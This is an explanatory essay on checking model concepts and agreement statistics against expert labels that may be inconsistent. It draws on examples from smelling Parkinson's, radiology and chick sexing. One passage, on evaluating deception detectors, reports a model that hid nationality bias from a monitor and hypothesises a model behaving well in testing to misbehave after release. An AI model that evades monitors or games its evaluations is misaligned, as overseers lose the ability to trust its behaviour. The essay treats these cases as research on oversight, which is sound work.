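# Checking a model's concepts against expert categories that experts cannot fully explain

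## Why expert labels are used to check models, and why they can fail

Researchers often check what a machine-learning model has learned by comparing it with experts at the same task. The experts label a set of cases, and the researchers look for the same distinction inside the model. If the model's distinction matches the labels, the researchers call it correct. This check depends on the experts' labels, but experts are often right without being able to say what they are responding to.

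Joy Milne, a retired nurse from Perth, is one such expert. She has hereditary hyperosmia, which, according to Scientific American, makes her hypersensitive to smell. When her husband Les was 33, she noticed that he had begun to have a subtle, musky odour. Twelve years later doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease, and she noticed the same smell at meetings of a Parkinson's charity. In 2012 she asked Tilo Kunath, a stem cell biologist, why nobody was using smell to detect the disease. Kunath and his colleagues gave her twelve T-shirts, six from patients and six from a control group. She picked out all six patients, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Discovering the smell of Parkinson's*, and one man from the control group. Eight months later that man told Kunath that he too had been diagnosed with Parkinson's.

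Milne scored eleven out of twelve on the day of the test, and eight months later her remaining answer also proved correct. Twelve shirts make a small test, but she has since done something similar with skin swabs. Walton-Doyle, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder*, gave her samples from three patients, three controls and nine people with a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's, without telling her how many of each there were. She told the patients from the controls every time. She also identified three of the nine people with the sleep disorder as having Parkinson's, and two of those three later showed signs of the disease.

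Some vocabulary helps here. A *concept* is a property that a person or a model uses to sort cases, such as "smells of Parkinson's" or "deceptive answer". A *concept label* is a human judgement that the concept is present in a case, or to what degree. The *reference standard* is the set of answers against which researchers score a person or a model, whether or not those answers are true. An *external outcome* is a fact that settles a case without expert opinion, such as a dissection or a later disease. In the T-shirt test the reference standard was the list of who had a diagnosis at the time, and the external outcome was what became of the man in the control group. (Strictly, a Parkinson's diagnosis is itself a doctor's judgement from symptoms and history, since no definitive test exists. But the doctors had eight more months of disease to go on.)

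A model given the same test would score twelve out of twelve if it reproduced the original list, even though the list is wrong about one man. A model that matched Milne would be right about him but lose a point. If we call a model's concept "correct" because it matches the labels, our judgment is only as reliable as those labels. The labels may be inconsistent, and the definition that the experts offer may leave out part of what they actually go by.

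### What it means to know something and not be able to say it

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist may ride well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi's explanation is that skilled people attend to a whole and only rely on its parts, as we attend to a friend's face and rely on the eyes and chin. Attending to the parts tends to spoil the performance, just as a word loses its meaning when you say it twenty times.

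Faces were Polanyi's best example of knowledge that people can't fully put into words. The British police of the time built likenesses from a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, and even then the composite was only one clue among others. Polanyi saw medical diagnosis the same way. A student can learn a list of symptoms from a textbook, but the list is useless until she has learned to apply it with patients.

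He also argued that teaching someone the word for a thing in the world eventually requires pointing at examples, and that the learner has to work out for himself what the word means. Labelling training data is a way of pointing at examples on a very large scale, and nothing guarantees that a model will generalize from them the way the expert did.

"The expert can't explain it" can mean several things, which people tend to confuse. The weakest claim is that the expert *has not said it*. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, describes knowledge that is tacit "for no deep reason": somebody is keeping a secret, or the expert doesn't realize that you need to be told. Milne, for example, told Kunath, who had run around the block several times in one of the T-shirts, that the smell was on the back of the neck and not under the arms. She could have told anyone who needed to know, so the remedy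 in such cases is to ask better questions.

A stronger claim is that experts cannot explain their judgement unaided, although somebody with the right instruments could. Polanyi allows for this. Motion studies can pick out some of the muscular acts in a skill, and he cites experiments in which people learned to anticipate an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when asked. Once someone had identified the cues, people could readily notice them in themselves. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing*, argues that expert recognition generally works like this, whether the expert is sexing day-old chicks or naming a distant bird from its overall look, which birdwatchers call its "jizz". Experts feel that they are seeing a whole, but they are relying on separate cues that they cannot find by introspection. His best evidence comes from reading. People asked whether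 a word names a flower often wrongly accept "rows", so they must be converting letters to sounds, even though most of them feel that they take words in at a glance.

Milne's ability to smell Parkinson's seems to be another example. *Discovery of Volatile Biomarkers of Parkinson's Disease from Sebum* (2019) reported a chemical signature that distinguished the skin oil of 43 patients from that of 21 controls, and confirmed it in 31 more people. In a later study, Walton-Doyle and colleagues could tentatively identify only 28 of the 85 chemical signals that best separated patients from controls. A chemical that separates the two groups is also not necessarily one that Milne smells.

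The strongest claim is that *nobody could say it*. Collins makes this claim only about knowledge that belongs to a social group, such as a master baker's sense of how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, and he qualifies it with "as far as we can foresee". The claim is hard to establish because repeated failures to explain something support it no more than they support the weaker claim that nobody has yet found the right instrument. Anyone who looks inside a model for an expert's concept is relying on the weaker claim.

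### Finding a concept in a model, or building one in

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tests two common ways to connect a human concept to a model. It uses the same data for both, 36,369 observations of knees, each with an X-ray. The task was to predict the osteoarthritis severity grade that radiologists assign by looking at features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

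A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to detect a concept. Start with an ordinary network that has learned to go straight from X-ray to grade, with nobody having mentioned bone spurs to it. For each X-ray, some layer of the network produces a list of numbers, *h*. The probe computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and training picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that bring the scores as close as possible to the radiologists' labels for bone spurs. The network itself stays as it was. If the scores also match the labels on X-rays that played no part in the fitting, then information about bone spurs is present in *h* in an easily readable form. That does not mean the network uses it. Koh and colleagues call probe accuracy necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a model, because even with a good probe it is unclear how to alter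 the activations so as to change that one concept and nothing else.

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them alone. In the knee version, one network *g* turns the X-ray *x* into ten numbers, one per concept, and a second network *f* turns those ten numbers into a grade:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Suppose the model predicts a bone spur and a severe grade, but a radiologist sees that the "spur" is an artefact of the image. She can set the spur's value to zero, run *f* again and see whether the grade drops. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the recorded labels cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade, on a scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck's concepts also correlated better with the radiologists' labels than the best probe's did,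 averaging 0.84 against 0.72.

Human labels enter these methods at different moments. With the probe they arrive after the network has finished training, once to fit the probe and again to score it. With the bottleneck they shape the model itself, so that errors in them can damage its predictions as well as its explanations. They then come back to score the concepts, and they come back once more as the "true" values in the simulated corrections. (The grade that both models predict is a radiologist's label as well. So the success of the corrections shows that radiologists' concept labels help to predict radiologists' grades, which is worth knowing but is not quite a fact about knees.)

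To produce these labels, two radiologists read each X-ray for the overall grade. A third helped settle certain kinds of disagreement, and in other cases the more senior reader's grade stood. Two readers also assessed joint space narrowing, but only one assessed each of the other concepts, including bone spurs. Nobody assessed those other concepts for people whose knees never reached the usual threshold for osteoarthritis, and the dataset's users filled in zeros. As a result, for many knees, "no bone spur" means that nobody recorded whether there was one.

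### Three ways for experts to disagree

Labels from a single reader look cleaner than they are because there are no other readers' labels to compare them with. Using several readers reveals disagreements, which have different causes and need to be handled accordingly.

Bone age, for example, is a measure of how far a child's skeleton has developed. A radiologist judges it by comparing an X-ray of the hand with an atlas of reference images and finding the closest match. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), based on eleven months of observing a US radiology department evaluate AI tools, reports that readings vary between radiologists and for the same radiologist on different occasions, and that physicians use different atlases. One radiologist could call a ten-year-old girl's X-ray normal and another could call it abnormal.

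Perhaps the second radiologist was tired, matched the wrong image, and would have said "normal" on another morning. This kind of error is noise. Showing her the X-ray again, adding more readers, and averaging the answers can reduce it, because stray errors in opposite directions mostly cancel.

Two radiologists may both estimate a child's bone age at eight and a half but disagree over how far it must be from the child's actual age to count as abnormal. If one uses a threshold of one year and the other uses two, they can reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. Showing them the X-ray again will produce the same two answers. Adding readers does not help much either, since a majority vote reflects only the threshold of the panel's middle member, and another panel may have a different one. It helps to record the estimated age instead of the verdict, and then to choose a cut-off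 openly by weighing the harm of missing a growth disorder against the harm of a needless referral.

Two radiologists may also disagree about a child's bone age because they use different atlases. In that case they are using "bone age" for two different measurements, and sorting children into different categories under the same name. Averaging their readings gives a number that belongs to neither scale. Recording graded judgments instead of definite ones doesn't help either, because the grades measure different things. Someone has to split the label in two and decide which one the model should learn.

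These cases look identical in a spreadsheet, where one label is "normal" and the other is "abnormal". Kappa, the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance, does not distinguish them either. Telling them apart takes extra data, such as repeat readings, the estimated ages and a record of which atlas was used, and in practice the sources of disagreement mix. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that comparisons of AI systems typically ignore the uncertainty in the experts' answers.

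### When a later fact can settle the case, and when nothing can

Sometimes later evidence corrects an expert's impression. Horsey describes birdwatchers who spotted a distant wader whose jizz, or overall impression, none of them recognised. Word spread and a crowd gathered. Eventually the bird landed near the hide and turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

In mammography, a biopsy or several years of patient records can show whether a suspicious region was cancer, and so whether the experts were wrong or had recognized it before it could be confirmed. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, showed 23 radiologists brief glimpses of mammograms, including some that earlier readers had reported as normal but that came from women who later developed cancer. The radiologists could detect something abnormal before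 there were overt signs. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found the same effect above chance, though the signal was weak. If these hunches had been scored against the original reports instead of the later diagnoses, the correct ones would have counted as false alarms.

Records of these outcomes are incomplete. Doctors biopsy women when someone already suspects cancer, so a cancer that everyone misses may go unrecorded for years.

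Lebovitz and colleagues describe bone age as having no absolute measure of performance and little prospect of more certainty from further tests. Where expert opinion is the only standard, a match between model and labels shows only that the model agrees with the experts, not that either is right. Disagreeing with the experts lowers a model's score equally whether the model is better or worse than they are. The department in the study tried five tools, all with high reported accuracy against expert labels, and none met expectations in use. One of the five was a mammography tool, so the existence of biopsies does not by itself prevent such failures. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the failures to what the labels left out. For instance, radiologists consider a mammogram together with other medical information, but the tool saw only a single image.

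The oversight of AI systems depends heavily on judgements that, like bone-age readings, cannot be checked against an external outcome. Some questions about a model do have outcomes, such as whether its code runs. But safety researchers also want to know *why* a model did something, and in particular whether it was trying to mislead anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet test a deception detector properly, because the field does not have enough examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Whether a statement is false can often be checked. Whether it was strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, depends on what the model believes and wants, and there is no definitive test for that. Waiting for an external outcome is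 not much of an option either, because a model that behaved well in testing so that it could misbehave after release would provide one only when it was already in use and could do harm.

Labellers who disagree about whether a model is being deceptive seem to be applying different standards more than making random errors. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. They raise the same doubt about a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. One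 labeller could reasonably call that deception and another a reflex, and adding a third labeller's vote would not settle which concept the detector should learn. Experiments can narrow the question. Researchers can test whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, or whether the model's behaviour adapts when they change what the prompt implies. Somebody still has to decide which pattern of results counts as "deceptive", and that decision is also an expert label.

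## How agreement is measured and what it can prove

Researchers who check a model against expert labels usually report the experts' agreement with one another as a single number, which can leave out a lot.

*Percent agreement*, written $P_o$, is the share of cases that two experts label the same way. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance alone. Two doctors who each call 10% of X-rays abnormal at random will agree on about 82% of the X-rays, because both will usually say "normal".

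*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting $P_e$, the agreement that two people would reach by luck, given how often each of them uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_{A,c}\,p_{B,c}$$

Here $p_{A,c}$ is the share of cases to which expert A gives label $c$. Kappa is 1 when the experts always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

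Suppose two experts look at 100 images and agree on 90 of them. Kappa still depends on how common the "yes" answers are:

| | Both say yes | Only A | Only B | Both say no | $P_o$ | $P_e$ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each says yes to 50 images | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Each says yes to 10 images | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Whether 0.44 is unfair to the experts depends on the question. If you want to know how many labels would change with the other expert doing the work, the answer is ten in a hundred either way. But if you want to find the concept inside a model, the second row is worrying, because the experts agreed on only five of the 15 images where at least one of them saw the concept.

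James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, discusses the κ paradox, in which kappa is low even though annotators mostly agree. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) gives a real example, in which three annotators assigned one of two labels to items from a language benchmark. All three agreed on 84% of the items, and pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time, yet kappa was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. These figures imply that one label made up about 92% of the answers. Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic that estimates chance agreement more reliably when one label dominates, was 0.88 on the same data. On the verbal scale that many papers borrow, 0.25 is "fair" and 0.88 is "almost perfect", though James notes that some people dispute the scale's cut-offs. It is better to ask for the full table of answers.

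Two extensions of kappa come up often. *Weighted kappa* is for ordered grades, where mistaking a 0 for a 3 is worse than mistaking a 2 for a 3. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, after giving each kind of disagreement a weight:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{c,d} w_{cd}\,O_{cd}}{\sum_{c,d} w_{cd}\,E_{cd}}$$

$O_{cd}$ is the share of cases that A grades $c$ and B grades $d$, and $E_{cd}$ is the share expected by chance. With linear weights, $w_{cd}$ grows in proportion to the distance between the grades, so on a scale from 0 to 3 an error of one grade counts a third as much as an error of three. With quadratic weights it counts a ninth as much. Switching to quadratic weights can therefore produce a much higher figure if most of the disagreements are between nearby grades.

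*Fleiss' kappa* handles more than two experts. If $n$ experts label each case, and $n_{ic}$ of them give case $i$ the label $c$, the agreement on that case is the share of pairs of experts who match:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)$$

When two out of three experts say yes, one of the three pairs of experts agrees, so $P_i$ is 1/3. The average of $P_i$ over all cases replaces $P_o$, and $P_e$ is the sum of the squares of the labels' overall shares. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

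### Experts who see the same thing and draw the line elsewhere

None of these formulas explains why the experts disagreed, and a simple model shows how much the reason can matter. Let $x$ be the severity an expert perceives in a case, and suppose expert $j$ says yes when $x$ exceeds a personal threshold $t_j$.

Suppose severity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Experts A and B perceive the same severity in every case, but A's threshold is 0 and B's is 1. A says yes to 50% of cases and B to 16%. They disagree whenever severity is between 0 and 1, which happens in 34% of cases, so they agree on 66%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is about 0.32.

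Two experts can appear to barely share a concept and yet rank a whole stack of images in the same order of severity. Ophthalmologists who grade plus disease, an eye condition of premature babies, seem to behave much like this.

If one expert says yes to 50% of cases and another to 16%, they must disagree on at least 34%, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.32. Anyone with the table of answers can work out this maximum. If the observed kappa is close to it, different thresholds for saying yes could account for most of the disagreement.

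A model that detects the same severity as the experts and uses a threshold of 0.5 would agree with A on 81% of cases and with B on 85%. It would agree with each expert more often than they agree with each other, even though it detects nothing that they miss.

### Asking the same expert twice

*Test-retest agreement* is how often one expert gives the same label when shown the same case again. A and B would score 100% because nothing about them is random. Real experts sometimes change their labels, and how often they do so gives an estimate of the noise. That estimate will be too low if they remember their first answers.

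Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, asked five procurement experts to sort sentences from commercial documents into four categories by the benefit each claimed: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, obligation and safety, or no persuasive value. The set contained 389 different sentences and 111 repeats, and each expert relabelled 62 repeats. The second label matched the first 71% to 90% of the time, depending on the expert. Fleiss' kappa between experts was about 0.28.

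Those two figures are on different scales because only the second corrects for chance. If the experts had used all four categories equally often, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that pairs of experts agreed on about 46% of sentences. Pairs could have agreed as often as the least consistent expert agreed with herself only if about three quarters of the labels had been in one category. So the experts were probably more consistent with themselves than with one another. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, found the same pattern in annotators who judged the sentiment of short texts. Self-agreement was higher than agreement between annotators in every dataset but one, which contained many poor annotations.

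In the procurement study, many of the experts' disagreements seem to be about the concept itself. One sentence described software that automates data processing and frees the team for strategic work. An expert could reasonably file that under efficiency, job satisfaction, or even compliance, since automation reduces human error. Experts also tended to change their minds on sentences that fitted several categories. Some of the apparent noise may therefore come from making people choose one answer when two are right.

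### How high a model can score

A little algebra shows that a classifier's score can exceed the agreement between annotators, although Mozetič and colleagues also proposed that this agreement is roughly the highest score a classifier can reach, and many researchers believe this.

Suppose that a yes-or-no question has a true answer, that two experts each get it right with probability $p$, and that they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

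$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2a-1}\right)$$

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, reports that researchers' confident choices between AI safety proposals matched their colleagues' choices 68% of the time. Setting $a = 0.68$ gives $p = 0.80$. A perfect judge agrees with an expert exactly when that expert is right, so the ceiling for agreement with one expert is 80%, not 68%.

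A model that scores 68% against one of these experts is about as good as the other expert. A model that scores 75% is right about 92% of the time, and so better than either expert, if its errors are also independent. A perfect judge would score higher against a panel than against a single expert. The majority of three such experts is right 90% of the time, so a perfect judge would score 90% against it.

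The equation has another solution, $p = 0.20$. Two experts who are each right one time in five agree as often as two who are each right four times in five, so their agreement can't be used to tell which pair is accurate. People usually dismiss the possibility that the experts are mostly wrong, and they are usually right to do so.

Shared errors are more of a worry. Suppose both experts are right on 54% of cases, both give the same wrong answer on 14%, and each is right on half of the remaining 32%. They still agree 68% of the time, but each is right only 70% of the time, so a perfect judge would score 70% against either expert's labels. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a looser limit that allows for shared errors. If annotators tend to be right on the same cases, their average accuracy is at most about the square root of their agreement, here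 82%, regardless of the number of possible labels.

Xu and colleagues also show that a model's agreement with the human labels can serve as a lower limit on its true accuracy. If this limit is above the upper limit for the annotators, the model is more accurate than the average annotator, even if nobody knows the true answers. This result assumes that, where the labels are wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as any particular wrong one. A model trained on the annotators' labels can easily learn their shared mistakes, which would violate this assumption.

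Simulations support the algebra. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, trained a simple model on 1,000 labels from two noisy simulated annotators. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16, but the model agreed with them at about 0.35. When they gave the annotators different thresholds, the model learned a compromise between the two and its advantage grew. They also cite 20 real systems that had scored above the agreement between annotators. Their own model scored below it in some settings, mostly where the annotators used a second cue that the model could not see. This is the main concern with experts who have tacit knowledge, because nobody can list the cues the model needs.

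### Testing the claim on real annotators

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) repeats the belief in a ceiling, and its data are a good test of that belief. Mendi and Bent studied a language model that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. They used GPT-5 to sort the model's stated reasons into five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. To check GPT-5, two people independently labelled the same 120 pieces of reasoning.

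The two people agreed with GPT-5 at kappas of 0.42 and 0.53, but they agreed with each other at only 0.21. Mendi and Bent concluded that people cannot apply the five types reliably, and that no automatic labeller can be more reliable than the categories it uses.

As a claim about scores, this is false on their own numbers, since GPT-5 agreed with each person at least twice as well as the two people agreed with each other. The derivation above predicts something like this. For two equally common labels, kappa is $2a - 1$, and the kappa between two experts is the product of the kappas that a perfect judge would have with each of them. (This roughly holds for five labels if the errors scatter evenly.) If GPT-5 were a perfect judge and the two people erred independently, the kappa between them should be the product of GPT-5's kappas with each, 0.42 × 0.53 ≈ 0.22, which is close to the observed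 0.21.

The raw counts support this. GPT-5 and the two people all gave the same label to 41 pieces, exactly two of them matched on 68, and all three differed on 11. The percentages that Mendi and Bent report imply that GPT-5 was the one that differed in only five of those 68. The two people agreed 46 times, and GPT-5 gave their answer in 41 of those cases.

Agreement with both people does not prove that GPT-5 is a perfect judge. The confidence interval for agreement between the two people runs from 0.10 to 0.32, which is wide enough that GPT-5 could be well short of perfect. GPT-5 may also make some of the same mistakes as each person, perhaps by relying on the same surface wording, which would raise its agreement with both. The people's errors also do not look purely random. One person used the label "synthesis or reframing" 16 times and the other used it 36 times, close to GPT-5's 34, so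 the two people seem to have had different thresholds for applying it.

A weaker version of Mendi and Bent's claim holds up. If people cannot apply a set of categories consistently, two people's labels are poor evidence that any person or machine has applied them correctly. Mendi and Bent themselves advise readers to ignore the absolute figures and only compare one model with another.

### Correcting for noisy labels

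For graded judgements, psychologists have long used a related formula, the *correction for attenuation*. Random noise in two measurements weakens the correlation between them, and if you know how noisy each one is, you can estimate what the correlation would have been without the noise:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, for example the correlation between an expert's first and second ratings. A model that always gives the same output for the same input has a reliability of 1.

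The concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays predicted concepts that correlated with radiologists' labels at 0.84 on average. Suppose, for illustration, that repeated readings by the same radiologist correlate at 0.80. Then a perfect model could reach only √0.80 ≈ 0.89, and the bottleneck model's corrected correlation would be 0.84 / 0.89 ≈ 0.94.

This correction is easy to misuse. The formula assumes that the noise is random and that the two measurements do not share it. If the reliability is low because the experts mean different things by the label, dividing by it gives the model credit for matching an idealised expert who may not exist. The result can even exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation. For GPT-5, the same kind of calculation, √(0.42 × 0.53 / 0.21), gives a correlation of 1.03 with the truth. Sampling error alone could explain this result, but with a large sample it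 would suggest that the assumptions are wrong.

### Estimating the truth and the errors together

Experts are rarely all equally good, and it would help to know whom to trust without having an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out a way to do this for patient records, in which observers make errors and the true answer may not be available. For a yes-or-no question it goes like this:

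1. Guess the true labels from the votes. If two of three experts call an image abnormal, start with a probability of 2/3 that it is.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and estimate each expert's error rates, meaning how often she says no to a "yes" case and yes to a "no" case. Estimate how common "yes" cases are as well.
3. Go back to each image and recalculate the probability of each answer, using the error rates from step 2.
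4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability that case $i$ has true label $c$ is proportional to

$$\pi_c \prod_j e_j(y_{ij} \mid c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is how common label $c$ is, and $e_j(y_{ij} \mid c)$ is the chance that expert $j$ gives the answer she gave if the truth is $c$. Say that one expert is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and that the two labels are equally common. The good expert says yes and the others say no. The score for "yes" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and for "no" it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The image is a "yes" with probability 0.89, although the majority voted no.

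The method can find the good expert without an answer key because an accurate expert agrees fairly often with everybody, while two poor ones agree with each other hardly more often than they would by chance. The multiplication for GPT-5 and its two annotators was the same idea done by hand.

But Dawid and Skene's method depends on the experts' errors being independent among cases with the same true answer. Suppose experts A and B learned the same mistake from the same teacher, so they give identical answers and are wrong on 20% of cases. C trained elsewhere and errs independently on 10%. C agrees with the other two on 74% of cases. The method will estimate that A and B are never wrong and that C is wrong 26% of the time. It will rate the best of the three as the worst, and running it longer or on more images will not help.

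*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes the general point for panels of language models: without independence, the votes no longer pin down the error rates, and at best one can put bounds on them. How much do errors overlap in practice? For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, a standard estimate of the number of independent judges they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

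In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, so together they provided only about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

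These are language models, which learn from much of the same text, and human experts may have less in common. But radiologists who learned bone age from the same atlas also have something like a shared training set, and Rair and colleagues make the same point about human panels in general. One response is to include the shared influence in the statistical model. *CARE* (2026) does this for AI judges and shows that leaving the influence out biases the combined label. Cases with known external outcomes are a more direct check, where they exist.

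The method assumes that each case has one true label, so it counts an expert with a stricter threshold than the others as making errors. But if no single threshold is correct, there may be no true label to recover. Researchers can instead preserve the disagreement by training on a *soft label*, the share of experts who chose each answer, as some have done for prostate cancer.

### Asking which of two is worse

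Another way to avoid the effect of thresholds is to show experts two images and ask which is more severe, instead of asking for a yes or no on each. The experts with thresholds of 0 and 1 agreed on 66% of their yes-or-no verdicts, but they would agree on every comparison.

The *Bradley–Terry model* turns comparisons into scores. Each image $i$ gets a score $s_i$, and the probability that an expert judges it more severe than image $j$ depends only on the difference:

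$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Experts choose one image over another 73% of the time if its score is 1 point higher, and 88% of the time if its score is 2 points higher. A computer finds the scores that make the experts' choices most probable. A hundred images make 4,950 possible pairs, but the experts need to judge only some of them, as long as those pairs link all the images together.

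*Elo ratings*, which come from chess, use the same curve in different units, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They change after every comparison:

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,(S - E)$$

$S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the win probability that the current ratings imply, and $K$ scales the rating change. An image rated 200 points above another should win 76% of the time. With $K = 32$, the higher-rated image gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it loses. The final ratings depend partly on the order of the comparisons, which is useful for chess players because their skill changes over time. X-rays don't change, so it is usually better to fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons at once.

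Comparisons also help to separate the three kinds of disagreement. Two experts who differ on the verdicts but agree on the comparisons probably have different thresholds. If one of them reverses her own choices when she is shown the same pairs again, those reversals are noise. If each is consistent but they rank the same pairs in opposite orders, they are probably judging different properties, so a single set of scores fitted to both would not describe either expert's judgments.

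The scores are only relative. They can rank a hundred knees by severity but don't show which ones need treatment, so someone still has to choose a cut-off. Giving each knee one score also depends on severity being a single property. If experts consistently judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, they may be weighing several properties, and no set of single scores can reproduce their judgments.

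### Agreeing and being right

All of these statistics measure *reliability*, which is how consistently people apply a label. They don't measure *validity*, which is whether the label captures what it is supposed to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid, and ten scales from the same faulty batch would agree with each other and all be wrong.

James warns that high agreement can come from guidelines that are too simple or biased, and that tight deadlines may raise agreement by pushing people towards superficial judgements. If you tell annotators to call any answer containing a false statement "deceptive", they will agree more, but they will be labelling falsehood rather than deception. Low agreement does not prove that the labels are bad, since the cases may be ambiguous.

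The reliability of an expert's ratings sets an upper limit on their validity. By the correction for attenuation, if an expert's repeated ratings correlate with each other at 0.5, they cannot be expected to correlate with the truth at more than √0.5, or about 0.71. But a perfectly consistent expert may be consistently wrong, so evidence of validity has to come from somewhere other than the labels, as it did when a later diagnosis showed that Joy Milne's one apparent mistake was correct.

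## Chick sexing and soybean disease: two attempts to put a skill into words

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from female ones soon after hatching, so they don't spend money feeding birds that will never lay. A professional sexer squeezes the chick to expose the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead inside the vent. The sexer looks at it for about half a second, then drops the chick into a tray. A good sexer sorts about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. These judgments can also be checked against the bird's anatomy. When sexers at a hatchery disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs.

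Sexers often cannot say how they decide. Horsey quotes one who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Outsiders have also struggled to find the difference between the sexes. The psychologist Irving Biederman studied a textbook figure of male and female beads, on and off, for almost two decades without success. Other psychologists who had tried the same figure admitted that they had failed too, except for one who claimed to have found the difference but heard the answer before anyone could check.

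Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, instead consulted Heimer Carlson of Petaluma, California, an expert who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched him sort several hundred, then gave him a copy of the figure, with nine pictures of each sex, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each picture. From his circles, they worked out that the male beads were convex and the female beads were flat or concave. They sketched the two shapes for Carlson, and he agreed that the difference was diagnostic.

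Carlson helped find the rule by pointing, but two specialists in perception, Biederman and Shiffrar, put it into words, and he recognised their description. Some sexers had come close, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". Biederman and Shiffrar had a theory about why this difference would work. A convex edge looks convex from almost any angle, but its length and degree of curvature seem to change as the viewer moves. People are much quicker and more accurate at judging properties that, like convexity, look the same as the viewer moves.

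### A minute of instruction

To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar showed the 18 pictures to 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks. They said that half the pictures showed males and asked the participants to sort them by intuition, without feedback. The participants at Santa Cruz then spent about a minute reading a one-page sheet on how to find the bead and judge its shape. In males the bead looks round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, while in females it looks flattish, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. The participants at Buffalo got no sheet, and both groups sorted the pictures again in a new order.

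Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% in the group given the sheet and fell slightly, from 59% to 54%, in the group without it. The paper describes the groups as halves of the 36 people but then counts 16 in the uninstructed group, so the instructed group may have had 18 members or 20. The groups were split by university, not at random. But the uninstructed group's scores provide no evidence that seeing the pictures a second time was enough to improve accuracy.

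Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience sorted the same pictures and got 72% right. The pictures, which T. H. Canfield had published in the early 1940s, illustrated rare and difficult types, so this result doesn't show that a minute of reading beats 24 years of practice. Canfield had also counted how often the types occurred in 10,000 chicks. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by these frequencies, expected accuracy was 84% for the professionals and 90% for the instructed novices. The professionals' figure is still far below their record at work. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the rest of the gap is due to the still pictures, since a sexer with a live chick can press and release the bead and watch its shape change.

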